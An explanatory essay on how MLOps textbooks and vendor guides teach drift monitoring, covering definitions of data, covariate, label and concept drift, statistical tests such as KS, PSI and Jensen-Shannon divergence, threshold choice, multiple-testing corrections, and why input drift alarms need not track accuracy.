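# How MLOps books teach drift monitoring, and how far it applies to language models

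## What do these books teach, and what kind of system do they have in mind?

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the engineering practice of deploying, monitoring and updating machine learning models in production (live use). In drift monitoring, one part of MLOps, engineers compare the data a live model receives with reference data, usually the training set or data from an earlier period in production. They raise an alert when the two differ by more than a set limit, and usually respond by retraining the model on newer data. *ML Operations*, a chapter of the open textbook *Machine Learning Systems* by Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard University, dates the name MLOps to around 2018. Since about 2020, engineers have been able to learn drift monitoring from industry books, university courses that draw on those books, and guides from makers of monitoring software.

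Chip Huyen opens *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, chapter 8 of her *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (O'Reilly, 2022), with a story an executive told her. His company hired a consulting firm to build a model to predict how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The work took six months, and the company was very happy with the result. A year later, its numbers were falling. The model kept overestimating demand for some items, which then expired, and underestimating demand for others, which led to lost sales. The inventory team corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts were too bad to use. The company could then pay the same consultants a great deal to update the model, pay another firm even more, or hire its own people to maintain it. Huyen's lesson is that a model still needs work after deployment, because its performance degrades over time in production.

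She does not name the company, and nobody in the story measures a distribution. Either a change in shoppers' habits or a broken data feed would explain the decline, so the story is weak evidence about drift. But it illustrates well the kind of system these books assume. The model takes a row of structured data (here perhaps the item, the week, recent sales and the price) and returns one number. The company owns the model or can pay somebody to change it, and the model does not change between updates. A week after each forecast, the company can compare it with actual sales. These are nearly the correct answer, but they miss what shoppers would have bought if an item had not sold out.

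Most of the other examples in this literature are similar. Reddi's chapter uses demand prediction for a ride service. In *Model Monitoring*, a chapter of the course book for BANA 7075 at the University of Cincinnati, Boehmke builds a monitor for a model that forecasts demand for apples. He also describes a grocery retailer whose typical forecast error grows from 50 units a week to 120. Language comes up occasionally. Boehmke applies the same routine to a customer support chatbot, suggesting that its operators could watch how often users rephrase or repeat a question, and retrain the model if its accuracy falls.

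### Labels, and how long they take

A ground truth label is the correct answer for a case, and what an engineer can monitor depends on how soon it arrives. Huyen (2022) discusses this before she defines any kind of drift in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, the lecture notes that share the chapter's title. She wrote the notes for CS 329S, her Stanford course on machine learning systems design.

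Some tasks have natural labels, meaning that the system can check its predictions, at least in part, without a person grading them. When a trip ends, for example, Google Maps can compare its estimated arrival time with the actual one. When a task has no natural label, engineers can often create a substitute, such as by inviting users of a translation service to submit better translations or by counting likes on a newsfeed.

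Huyen calls the time between a prediction and the feedback on it the feedback loop length. For recommended posts or videos, it may be seconds. For a service like Stitch Fix, which sends clothes to customers, it can be weeks, because customers have to try them on. Fraud detection takes longer still, because customers typically have one to three months to dispute a card payment, and the bank can presume a payment was legitimate only once that period has passed without a dispute. Labels this late are good enough for a quarterly report but little use for catching a fault early. Huyen remarks that by the time a team has found and fixed a broken fraud model, the payments it let through might have bankrupted a small business.

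Many labels are also partly guesses. Users rarely reject a recommendation explicitly, so engineers count it as bad if the user doesn't click on it within a set window. A short window yields labels sooner but marks some items as failures too early. Huyen cites a study by Twitter's advertising team, which found that most clicks on an advertisement came within five minutes but some came hours later, so a short window understates the click rate.

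The books emphasize inputs because labels can be late, missing or wrong. If engineers always had prompt, correct labels, they could simply track accuracy. Huyen argues that accuracy is the natural thing to watch first, because a shift in the data is a problem only if it makes the model perform worse. Without timely labels, engineers are left with the input data. She reports that most drift detection in industry looks for changes in the inputs, especially in individual features (the columns of the data).

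### The books and the people who wrote them

*Introducing MLOps* (O'Reilly, 2020) is the earliest of the main texts. Mark Treveil wrote it with colleagues at Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and running models. In the seventh chapter, *Monitoring and Feedback Loop*, they divide monitoring into two levels. At the resource level, engineers check whether the system is running and has enough memory and processing power. At the performance level, they check whether the model still represents the pattern of incoming data and works as well as it did during design. Software engineers had long known how to monitor resources. Treveil and his colleagues write that performance is harder to monitor because a model's quality depends on how representative its training data are.

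Two O'Reilly books followed in 2022. *Reliable Machine Learning*, by Cathy Chen, Niall Richard Murphy, Kranti Parisa, D. Sculley and Todd Underwood, comes out of site reliability engineering, the discipline developed at Google to keep large services running. Sculley had led an influential 2015 paper on the hidden maintenance burden of machine learning. The book's ninth chapter, *Monitoring and Observability for Models*, starts with production monitoring in general, then adds the complications of machine learning. It is also more open than most about the state of the craft, which it describes as a frontier and closer to an art than a science.

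The other book is Huyen's *Designing Machine Learning Systems*. Huyen had worked at NVIDIA, Netflix and Snorkel AI, and when the book appeared she was a co-founder of Claypot AI, which offered a platform for real-time machine learning. In its repository, Huyen (2022) writes that the book is for engineers and their managers and leans toward large systems at medium to large enterprises and fast-growing startups. She expects some readers to have little feedback on how their models perform after deployment. The repository lists translations into more than ten languages.

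The later texts put monitoring in a similar place. *Machine Learning System Design* (Manning, 2025), by the practitioners Valerii Babushkin and Arseny Kravchenko, covers it in chapter 14, *Monitoring and reliability*. They treat software health, data quality and model quality as separate subjects, and put data drift and concept drift under model quality. They consider models inevitably prone to degrade because the data in use differ from the training data. Reddi presents gradual, unannounced decline as the reason MLOps exists. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025), a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, covers the whole product around a model, from requirements to responsible use, and drift is a smaller part of the book. In an early chapter, *From Models to Systems*, he mentions routine updates for distribution shift as one of several reasons manual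 steps in training and deployment become tedious and error-prone.

Tool makers supply much of the rest. Evidently AI's *ML monitoring* page collects introductions to data drift and concept drift, tutorials that use the company's open-source software, and experiments comparing drift detection methods. NannyML, a competitor, has a similar collection, including a three-part series on distribution shift and a post warning that data drift can be misleading. Databricks, which sells a data and machine learning platform, taught the same outline in *Designing Better MLOps Systems* (2022): establish trusted baseline data, track four kinds of drift, and check subsets of the data, because an average can hide a harmful change.

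These companies earn money when engineers decide they need monitoring, and so did some of the book authors. Huyen mentions in a footnote to her lecture notes that she is working on a product that can compare distributions minute by minute. NannyML has an interest in warning about plain drift detection, because its own software estimates a model's performance without labels. These interests don't show whether the methods work, but they are a reason to be careful with claims about how common and how costly drift is. Reddi's chapter describes a retailer whose recommendation model first raised sales by 15%, then decayed over six months until it had cost about $10 million, but it names neither the retailer nor a source. Huyen is more guarded about vendors than her own position might suggest. She notes that some of them claim their tools can choose the data for retraining, and that she could not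 verify this. She also reports an estimate by the chief technology officer of a monitoring company that human errors cause 80% of the drifts his service catches.

University teachers also use this material in their courses. Zarezade (2023), in *Model Monitoring*, a lecture for course CE 40959 at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, follows Huyen's notes nearly heading by heading. VanderLinden, in *Model Monitoring*, a unit at Calvin University in Michigan, refers students to her book by its initials. Romero at Télécom SudParis puts the book's title on his slides, and Brabec (2025), in *ML System Design and Architecture*, quotes it to students at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Boehmke sends his students to a guide by Evidently, a vendor, for further reading on both data drift and concept drift.

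### The vocabulary of drift

The definitions rest on a little probability. Write X for the inputs to a model and Y for the correct answer. P(X) is the distribution of inputs: how often each kind of case turns up. P(Y) is the distribution of correct answers. P(Y|X) is the chance of each answer given an input, for example the chance that an email is spam given its text, and P(X|Y) runs the other way, from the answer to the inputs that go with it. The chance of seeing a particular input together with a particular answer splits in two ways:

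P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Each named shift says which factor moves. With one example each, the terms are:

- Data drift is any change in P(X), whatever happens to the correct answers. Boehmke describes a retail chain that trained a stock model mostly on sales in its shops and then promoted a mobile app. Online orders, of which the model had seen few, became a large part of the business.
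- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In one of Huyen's examples a model predicts which free users will start to pay. A marketing campaign brings in richer users, but the chance that a user with a given income converts is what it was.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Dataset Shift*, a lecture in a machine learning for healthcare course at MIT, gives the case of diagnosis when a disease becomes more or less common. More patients may have it, but those who do show the same symptoms as before.
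- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Huyen's example is a three-bedroom apartment in San Francisco that could cost $2,000,000 before COVID-19 and $1,500,000 after many people had left the city.
- Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of the model's own outputs, which engineers can see without any labels. Zarezade's example is a classifier that has answered False to everything for the last ten minutes.

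Research on deployed models uses the terms covariate shift, label shift and concept drift in the same way. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), for instance, uses them to sort changes in medical data. The teaching texts are less consistent, and some of the differences matter.

Reddi's chapter defines data drift as a shift in inputs that degrades accuracy, and Huyen defines a data distribution shift as a change that makes predictions less accurate. By these definitions, a shift that doesn't reduce accuracy isn't drift. But a monitor that compares inputs can't measure whether accuracy has fallen, so it detects data drift only in the neutral sense listed above. A reader who learns one of these definitions and then gets a drift alert may assume that accuracy has fallen.

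Concept drift has a broad and a narrow definition. Huyen and Zarezade use the narrow one, which requires P(X) to stay the same while P(Y|X) changes. This leaves no name for the common case in which both change. Huyen's term "feature change" covers part of this gap, such as when a column switches from ages in years to ages in months. The deep learning textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* also doesn't require the change to happen over time. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right answer for the same input depends on where the user is.

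Wong's *Distribution Shift*, lecture notes at the University of Pennsylvania, describes covariate shift as a change in the features while the label distribution stays the same. If "label distribution" means P(Y), this definition excludes most covariate shifts, because a change in the features usually changes the proportion of each label too. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software tool, warns that real events often involve covariate shift, label shift and concept drift all at once. Under the strict definitions, this is impossible, because concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) and covariate shift rules that out. P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, which is probably the intended meaning. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* lists domain shift as a fourth type alongside the usual three.

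The hardest confusion to notice is between the correct answer and the model's answer. Huyen introduces Y as the model's "outputs" and then uses it for the labels. Boehmke at one point defines concept drift as a change in the relationship between input features and predictions. Taken literally, this cannot happen to the systems he has in mind, because a trained model is a fixed function until someone changes it, and it returns the same number for the same row. In concept drift, the correct answer changes while the model still predicts $2,000,000 for the apartment.

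These books use the same fact to interpret prediction drift. If the function is fixed, the distribution of its outputs can change only when the distribution of its inputs does, so Zarezade teaches that a change in predictions generally points to a change in inputs. None of the standard terms describes a model that starts to answer the same input differently, because the engineers who use the terms would know about the change, having deployed the new version themselves.

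### The breast cancer example

Huyen illustrates covariate shift with a model that estimates breast cancer risk from age. The training data come from a clinic, and because doctors encourage women over 40 to have checkups, these women make up a larger share of the training data than of the people the model is used on. This is covariate shift because the distribution of ages, P(X), differs between training and use, while the chance of cancer at a given age, P(Y|X), stays the same.

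She then uses the same case as an example of label shift as well. The training data contain more older women and therefore more cancers, so P(Y) also differs between the two sets. She writes that a patient with cancer has the same probability of being over 40 whichever set they are picked from, which would make P(X|Y) equal in both.

Numbers show that the last step fails. Suppose that the risk is 2% over 40 and 0.5% under it, and that women over 40 make up 80% of the training data and 40% of the cases in production. For every 10,000 women:

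| | Training | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Women over 40 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Cancers over 40 (2%) | 160 | 80 |
| Women under 40 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Cancers under 40 (0.5%) | 10 | 30 |
| All cancers | 170 | 110 |
| Share of patients over 40 | 94% | 73% |

A patient from the training data has a 94% probability of being over 40, compared with 73% for a patient from production. This means P(X|Y) has changed, and this is only covariate shift.

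This result doesn't depend on the particular figures. Rearranging the two ways of splitting P(X, Y) gives P(X|Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) / P(Y). Under covariate shift P(Y|X) is fixed, so P(X|Y) can stay the same only if P(X) changes by the same factor for every input that can have the label. Women of every age can get breast cancer, so the factor would have to be the same for all ages. Since the shares must add up to 100% in both sets, that factor can only be 1, which means there is no shift. The two kinds of shift can coincide when each input is compatible with only one label, but in risk prediction the same input can have different labels.

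Huyen's next example also has a problem, because what she calls label shift fits her own definition of concept drift. To show that not all covariate shifts result in label shifts, she asks the reader to imagine a preventive drug that every woman takes and that lowers cancer risk at all ages. The risk at a given age has changed, so this is not covariate shift, but the age distribution of the patients has not, so she calls it label shift. If the drug halves every woman's risk and the mix of ages stays as it was in training, the 10,000 women now include 80 patients over 40 and 5 under 40, so 94% of patients are still over 40, as her claim requires. Strict label shift also requires the age distribution of healthy women to stay the same. It moves by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is close enough for a rare disease. But the example also meets her definition of concept drift, because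 the same inputs now have different answers while P(X) is unchanged.

Zarezade's slides repeat the error, giving P(age over 40 given cancer) as equal in training and production for both the clinic and the drug. His drug example also lets the share of women over 40 fall in production. With the figures above, and a drug that halves every risk, the share of patients over 40 would again drop from 94% to 73%. Fraida Fund's *Deployment*, a set of slides from another course, uses the clinic only as an example of covariate shift, which is correct. The copy of the lecture notes on Huyen's website still contained the passage in May 2026. The printed book probably contains it too, because leahnote01, a reader, repeats the claim about the two patients in a summary of *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, but this evidence is second-hand.

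The slip matters because the two diagnoses call for different corrections here, although Huyen says that the methods for label shift resemble those for covariate shift. A model that has learned the correct risk for each age group needs no correction when the mix of ages changes, because the risks are still 2% and 0.5%. The standard correction for label shift multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. In this example, the overall rate falls from 1.7% to 1.1% of women, so an engineer who applied the correction would cut the predicted risk for a woman over 40 from 2% to about 1.3%, even though her actual risk had not changed.

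## How does a drift monitor decide that data have changed?

A drift monitor is a program that repeats the same comparison at regular intervals. Baier and Dragiev's *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems* describes one for a model that estimates the risk that an online shopper won't pay. A payment provider uses the estimate to decide whether the shopper may pay after delivery. It can take weeks to learn whether the shopper paid, so the monitor checks the model's inputs instead of its accuracy. Every t seconds, it takes the last n requests, computes the distribution of each feature, and measures its distance from that feature's distribution in the training data. If the distance for any feature exceeds a set threshold, the monitor alerts an operator, who looks for the cause.

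An engineer who sets up this loop has to choose what to watch, which reference data and time window to use, which statistic to compute and where to put the threshold. These choices matter because two standard methods can give opposite answers on the same data.

### What to watch

Huyen lists four things to monitor, in the order a system produces them: raw inputs, features, predictions and accuracy. Each processing step can introduce a bug, so a change that appears later in the sequence is more likely to come from a processing error. But later data are also easier to monitor, because they are more structured and closer to what the company cares about.

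Raw inputs come from several sources in different formats. A separate data platform team often controls them, so machine learning engineers may see only partly processed data. Features are more consistent in format, and engineers can start with checks that need no statistics, such as whether a value lies in an acceptable range, matches a text pattern or belongs to a fixed list. But a company may run hundreds of models with hundreds or thousands of features each, and computing even simple statistics for all of them every hour takes a lot of memory and processing power.

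Predictions are usually a single number or category, so they are easy to plot and test. Accuracy is the most direct measure, but it needs labels. When labels are missing, partial feedback can help. Huyen's example is a video recommender whose users click as often as before but finish fewer of the videos, which might mean the recommendations are getting worse.

MLflow's vendor guide *Why Monitor Model Drift in Production* recommends adding layers of monitoring one at a time. Engineers start with data quality checks, such as counts of missing values, then monitor input distributions and predictions, and add accuracy once they have labels.

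Monitoring features for change can also miss two kinds of problem, both of which Baier and Dragiev point out. The first is data that should have changed but didn't. If another team stops updating a table, a feature that the model reads from it may keep the same distribution while its values go out of date. The second is a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose two yes-or-no features used to agree in every case and now disagree in every case, with each still "yes" half the time. A monitor that tests each feature separately will miss this change, even though the model is now receiving combinations that never occurred before.

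### Reference data and time windows

Many companies use the training data as the reference and compare it with production data hourly or daily, according to Huyen. MLflow advises engineers to save this reference data when they deploy the model, along with the model's predictions on validation data, because rebuilding it six months later is often impossible.

A short window of current data picks up changes quickly but is noisy. Baier and Dragiev show this with simulated data. They drew 10,000 training values from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a variance of 10, then generated live values one at a time. Every 50 steps they computed the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. While the data were unchanged, the distance was rather high with a window of 10 values but stayed low with a window of 1,000.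 When they cut the mean of the live data to 90, however, the distance rose slowly with the longer window, because it still contained many old values. They advise using the smallest window that keeps the distance low when the data haven't changed. The simulated change was very large, about three standard deviations, and subtler changes need longer windows.

Huyen also distinguishes sliding statistics, which are computed afresh for each window, from cumulative statistics, which keep adding new data to the old. Cumulative statistics are poor at detecting short failures because they average recent results with all the earlier ones. Suppose a model handles the same number of cases every hour and is 90% accurate for 16 hours, then 60% accurate for two. Hourly accuracy drops to 60%, but cumulative accuracy falls only to 86.7%.

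Another problem is that regular cycles can look like drift. In one of Huyen's examples, day 15 looks like a shift when the reference data cover days 9 to 14, but looks normal when they cover days 1 to 14, because the longer period contains the whole weekly pattern. Baier and Dragiev simulate a feature that counts payments in the last hour and so rises and falls during the day. Compared with the training data as a whole, it seems to drift every day, even with a window of 1,000. Their solution is to compare data from the same time of day, for example data from 2 p.m. with training data from around 2 p.m.

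This leaves little reference data for each comparison. A week has 168 hours, so 10,000 training cases spread evenly across them would provide about 60 per hour. If the training data cover only March to September, there are no reference data for December.

### Measuring the difference

This example shows how the main statistics behave. An engineer sorts the reference values of a feature into four bins, from lowest to highest, with 25% of cases in each. In the current data, the same bins hold 35%, 25%, 25% and 15% of cases, so in effect 10% of all cases have moved from the top bin to the bottom one.

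**Summary statistics.** The simplest method is to compare means, medians, variances or quantiles. If the bins are numbered 1 to 4, the mean falls from 2.5 to 2.2. Huyen considers this method a good start but far from sufficient, because different distributions can have similar summaries. For example, a feature that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A bell curve can have the same mean and variance, but most of its values lie between −1 and 1, where the first feature has none.

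**The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test.** This is a two-sample test, meaning a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the example, the running totals are 25, 50, 75 and 100% in the reference data and 35, 60, 85 and 100% in the current data. If cases are spread evenly within each bin, the largest gap, D, is 0.10. For two large samples of n cases each, the result is significant at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This limit is 0.192 with 100 cases per sample and 0.019 with 10,000.

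Statistics How To's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* correctly explains that the KS test is more sensitive at the center of a distribution than in the tails. MLflow claims the opposite, and so recommends the test for features where fraud shows up in the extreme values. Both cumulative curves start at 0 and end at 1, so there is little room for a gap between them at either end. If only the largest 1% of payments change, and they remain the largest 1%, the largest gap, D, can't exceed 0.01. An engineer would need about 37,000 cases in each sample for a gap of that size to be significant.

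**The population stability index (PSI).** PSI compares the bins directly. With r_i for the share of reference cases in bin i and c_i for the current share:

PSI = Σ (c_i − r_i) × ln(c_i / r_i)

Both factors have the same sign, so every bin adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. In the example, the bottom bin adds 0.10 × ln(1.4) = 0.034, the top bin adds −0.10 × ln(0.6) = 0.051, and the middle bins add nothing. PSI is therefore about 0.085.

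The score depends on how the engineer draws the bins. Merging the two lower bins into one and the two upper bins into another turns the same data into 60% and 40% against 50% and 50%, and PSI falls to 0.041. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that PSI becomes infinite when a category appears in one sample but not the other. Programmers often avoid this by replacing zero with a small number, but the number they pick affects the result. If a bin held 1% of the reference data and is now empty, replacing zero with 0.0001 adds 0.046 to PSI, while replacing it with 0.000001 adds 0.092.

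**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** PSI is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, one in each direction, where KL(c‖r) = Σ c_i × ln(c_i / r_i). Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead compares each distribution with their average, m:

JSD = ½ KL(c‖m) + ½ KL(r‖m), where m_i = (c_i + r_i) / 2

Because m_i is above zero whenever either share is, a bin that is empty in only one sample doesn't make the score infinite. The score can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and in the example it is 0.0105. For small shifts it is close to one eighth of PSI, so the two measures rank those shifts in almost the same order.

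Some tools report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.102 here. An engineer who sets a threshold of 0.1 would get an alert from the distance but not from the divergence, and so needs to know which one the software returns.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** The methods so far usually take one feature at a time. MMD can compare whole rows. It needs a kernel, k, which is a function that scores how similar two rows are, for instance from 1 for identical rows down to nearly 0 for very different ones. For reference rows x and x′ and current rows y and y′:

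MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both samples come from the same distribution, rows are about as similar across the samples as within them, and MMD is close to zero. To estimate how large a value chance could produce, the software pools the rows, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and recomputes MMD. With a suitable kernel, MMD can detect the two features that switched from agreeing to disagreeing. But MMD is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. In 2022 Huyen knew of no company that used it.

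An engineer can also **train a classifier to tell old data from new**. The engineer labels reference rows "old" and current rows "new", trains the classifier on half of each, and tests it on the rest. If the data haven't changed, the classifier should be right about half the time on equal numbers of each, and a binomial test shows whether its score is better than chance. In the example, the best possible classifier guesses "new" for the bottom bin and "old" for the top one, and is right 55% of the time. A score of 55% becomes significant with about 385 test cases in total. One advantage is that the engineer can look at the rows the classifier is most confident are new.

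In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several of these methods on two sets of small images. They altered the images or the mix of classes, for example by adding noise or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. The old-or-new classifier detected 21% of the shifts with 100 current images and 67% with 10,000. The best method overall ran KS tests on the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier, and detected 47% and 79% with the same numbers of images. They were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which they ran on at most 1,000 images because it takes a lot of computation.

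The best method in this study was thus a form of prediction drift monitoring, which is convenient because the deployed model already produces the numbers it requires. But the shifts were artificial, and the detection rates depend on which shifts the researchers chose. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected slight noise only 10% of the time.

### Where the PSI thresholds come from

MLflow gives the usual interpretation of PSI, in which a value below 0.1 means the feature is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift worth investigating, and above 0.25 means significant drift that needs fast action. These numbers come from credit scoring, where banks compare current loan applicants with the people whose records they used to build a scorecard. Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute both cut-offs to Lewis. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*,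 call such rules of thumb arbitrary and find little documentation of PSI's origins. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, writes that people use these rules without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real shifts.

The cut-offs are useful in banking because a shared convention helps a bank explain its models to a regulator, even if the exact numbers are arbitrary. Yurdakul notes that a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve. Pruitt (2010) lists compliance with regulatory reviews among the reasons his company, the card issuer PREMIER Bankcard, needed the index. It is much less clear why the same numbers should suit a film recommender or a demand forecast.

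The chance that PSI exceeds a fixed cut-off without drift also depends on sample size. When n current cases come from the reference distribution, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins. This distribution has a mean of B − 1, so PSI averages about (B − 1)/n by chance alone. With ten bins and 100 current cases, the average is 0.09, and PSI exceeds 0.1 about 35% of the time without drift. With 10,000 cases, the average is 0.0009.

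If the reference data are also a sample of 100, the average doubles to 0.18 and PSI exceeds even 0.25 nearly one time in five. Potgieter and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual cut-offs lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and too rarely when they are large.

Sampling also affects the result when drift is real but near a cut-off. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change designed to produce a PSI of about 0.25. The PSI was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated data sets, so the same change would fall in different bands depending on the sample.

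Vendors don't agree on the thresholds either. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* puts severe drift at 0.2 instead of 0.25. It sensibly advises users to adjust the thresholds based on how well they correspond to model performance. But it also claims that PSI tends to increase with sample size, and suggests that larger thresholds may be appropriate for larger samples. With fixed bins, the PSI caused by chance differences instead shrinks as samples grow.

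### The same shift at two sample sizes

The four-bin example shows how PSI cut-offs and significance tests come apart:

| | 100 cases per sample | 10,000 cases per sample |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Alert if PSI exceeds 0.1? | No | No |
| KS distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KS limit at the 5% level | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| p-value of the KS test | about 0.70 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Alert at the 5% level? | No | Yes |

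With these proportions, PSI stays below the usual threshold at any sample size, but the KS result becomes significant at about 370 cases per sample. An engineer who increases the window from 300 cases to 400 could therefore start getting alerts about a feature that has not changed for months.

MLflow lists PSI above 0.25 and a low KS p-value side by side as alert thresholds. PSI measures the size of the difference, while the KS p-value also depends on the amount of data, so a large enough sample makes almost any difference significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers go from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is significant, but they think most practitioners would not call the attribute unstable. The PSI is 0.0001.

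A drift monitor can consider both the statistical significance of a change and its size. Du Pisanie and colleagues show how to use simulation to find a significance threshold for any score on binned data. The software draws many random samples, each the size of the current data, using the reference data's share in each bin. It computes the score for each sample and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. An engineer could then require a score to be above this threshold and also large enough to matter. Potgieter and colleagues propose a chi-square statistic whose critical values depend on the sample size, the number of bins and how much change a bank will tolerate.

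Someone still has to decide how much change matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a different score, the average change in each bin relative to its normal variation, and recommend treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. The four-bin example scores 0.115, which is practically significant on their scale, but the same change counts as not substantial on the PSI scale. Neither score reflects how the model uses the feature, so the scores alone can't show which classification is right.

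### What a p-value means

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples come from the same distribution. In lecture notes, Huyen writes that a statistically significant difference is very unlikely to be a random fluctuation, and that the two samples therefore come from distinct distributions. This common mistake treats the p-value as the probability that the samples come from the same distribution, which also depends on how often features drift and how good the test is at detecting it.

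Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 features for drift at the 5% significance level, 10 of them have really drifted, and the test detects 80% of real drifts. The test will find 8 of the 10, but it will also flag about 50 of the 990 features that haven't changed. About 86% of the alerts are then due to chance, even though every one is statistically significant.

Huyen warns that a statistically significant difference may not matter in practice. She suggests that a difference found in a small sample is probably serious, and one that takes a huge sample to detect is probably not worth worrying about. This rule is reasonable for a single planned test, because only a large difference is likely to be significant in a small sample. It works less well for a monitor that checks hundreds of features, since chance will make some of them look very different on any given day.

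### False alarms from many features

If a monitor runs 200 independent tests a day at the 5% level, it will send an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 alerts a day when nothing has drifted. The probability that it sends none on such a day is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 200 features a p-value has to be below 0.05/200 = 0.00025 to raise an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% at most, whether or not the features are related. That could still mean a false alarm on about 18 days a year.

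The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. At the corrected level, the shift in the four-bin example becomes significant at about 900 cases per sample instead of 370.

A less strict alternative is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alerts that are false. The software sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 2 × 0.05/200, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that feature and all those before it. When many features have changed, this finds more of them than Bonferroni does. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways.

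Both corrections deal with many features on the same day, but a monitor also repeats its tests over time. If it tests the last 1,000 requests and then tests again after 50 more, the two windows share 950 requests, so one unlucky batch can set off a long run of alerts. Requests within a window may also be related, such as when one customer sends 300 of them. The usual formulas treat these 300 requests as independent, so they give p-values that are too small. Rabanser and colleagues left related data in a continuous stream to future work.

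### Alerts and dashboards

Huyen divides an alert into three parts: a policy, which sets the condition for sending it; the channels used to send it, such as email or Slack; and a description that helps the recipient understand what has happened. The description often links to a runbook, a set of standard instructions for dealing with the problem.

The policy can require a condition to last for some time. If the monitor with 200 features sent an alert only when a feature failed two days in a row, it would average 200 × 0.05² = 0.5 false alerts a day instead of 10, if the two days' data are independent. But it would detect a real change at least a day later.

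Engineers often choose thresholds by trial and error. Baier and Dragiev describe the typical approach as starting with a low threshold and raising it slightly when alerts turn out to be false. This removes unnecessary alerts, but a missed shift produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to lower the threshold again. Engineers can check for missed shifts by replaying old data with known faults, such as prices in cents instead of euros, and seeing whether the monitor detects them.

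Drift scores usually appear on a dashboard next to ordinary software measurements. Manning's *Monitoring and explainability*, a chapter of a recent engineering book, covers basic monitoring, logs and alerts before data drift. Dashboards also let product managers and other non-engineers follow how a model is doing. But Huyen warns that too many charts are counterproductive, and that reading them takes experience and some statistics. She includes two graphs of a model's loss (a measure of its error) that fluctuate a lot, and admits she can't tell whether either contains a shift.

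## Does a drift alarm mean that the model has got worse?

A drift alarm does not necessarily mean that the model has got worse. Accuracy depends on the correct answers, which a drift monitor usually lacks. Inputs can drift while accuracy rises, and accuracy can also fall sharply without any change in the inputs.

Suppose a shop uses a model to predict whether customers will pay their bills. Its predictions are correct for 95% of returning customers (group A) and 80% of new customers (group B). With 80% of customers in group A, its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%. The table shows how overall accuracy could change if accuracy on group B stays at 80%. The last column gives the PSI for the mix of the two groups.

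| | Share in group A | Accuracy on A | Overall accuracy | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 80% | 95% | 92% | 0 |
| Group A grows | 95% | 95% | 94.25% | 0.23 |
| Group A shrinks | 60% | 95% | 89% | 0.20 |
| Correct answers change in A | 80% | 75% | 76% | 0 |

If a loyalty scheme brings in more returning customers, the model's accuracy rises because it is good at predicting them. PSI also rises, to 0.23, which is near the top of MLflow's "moderate" band and above Minitab's cut-off for severe drift. If a campaign attracts new customers instead, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, but PSI is slightly lower than with the loyalty scheme.

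In the last row, the customers look the same as before, but some returning customers have stopped paying, perhaps because their rent, which isn't one of the model's inputs, has gone up. Accuracy falls by 16 points, although neither the inputs nor the predictions change.

### Why concept drift can be invisible

The last row illustrates a general result. Because a trained model is a fixed function, f, the share of cases that get prediction y is:

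P(f(X) = y) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which f(x) = y

The right-hand side depends only on the inputs and the model. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of predictions, whatever happens to P(Y|X). This also applies to the model's confidence scores and anything else computed from the inputs and the model alone.

Under pure concept drift, a monitor without labels receives data with the same distribution as before, so it raises alarms exactly as often as if nothing had changed. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it will raise an alarm 5% of the time, however far accuracy has fallen. A larger sample or a better statistical test can't help it detect the drift.

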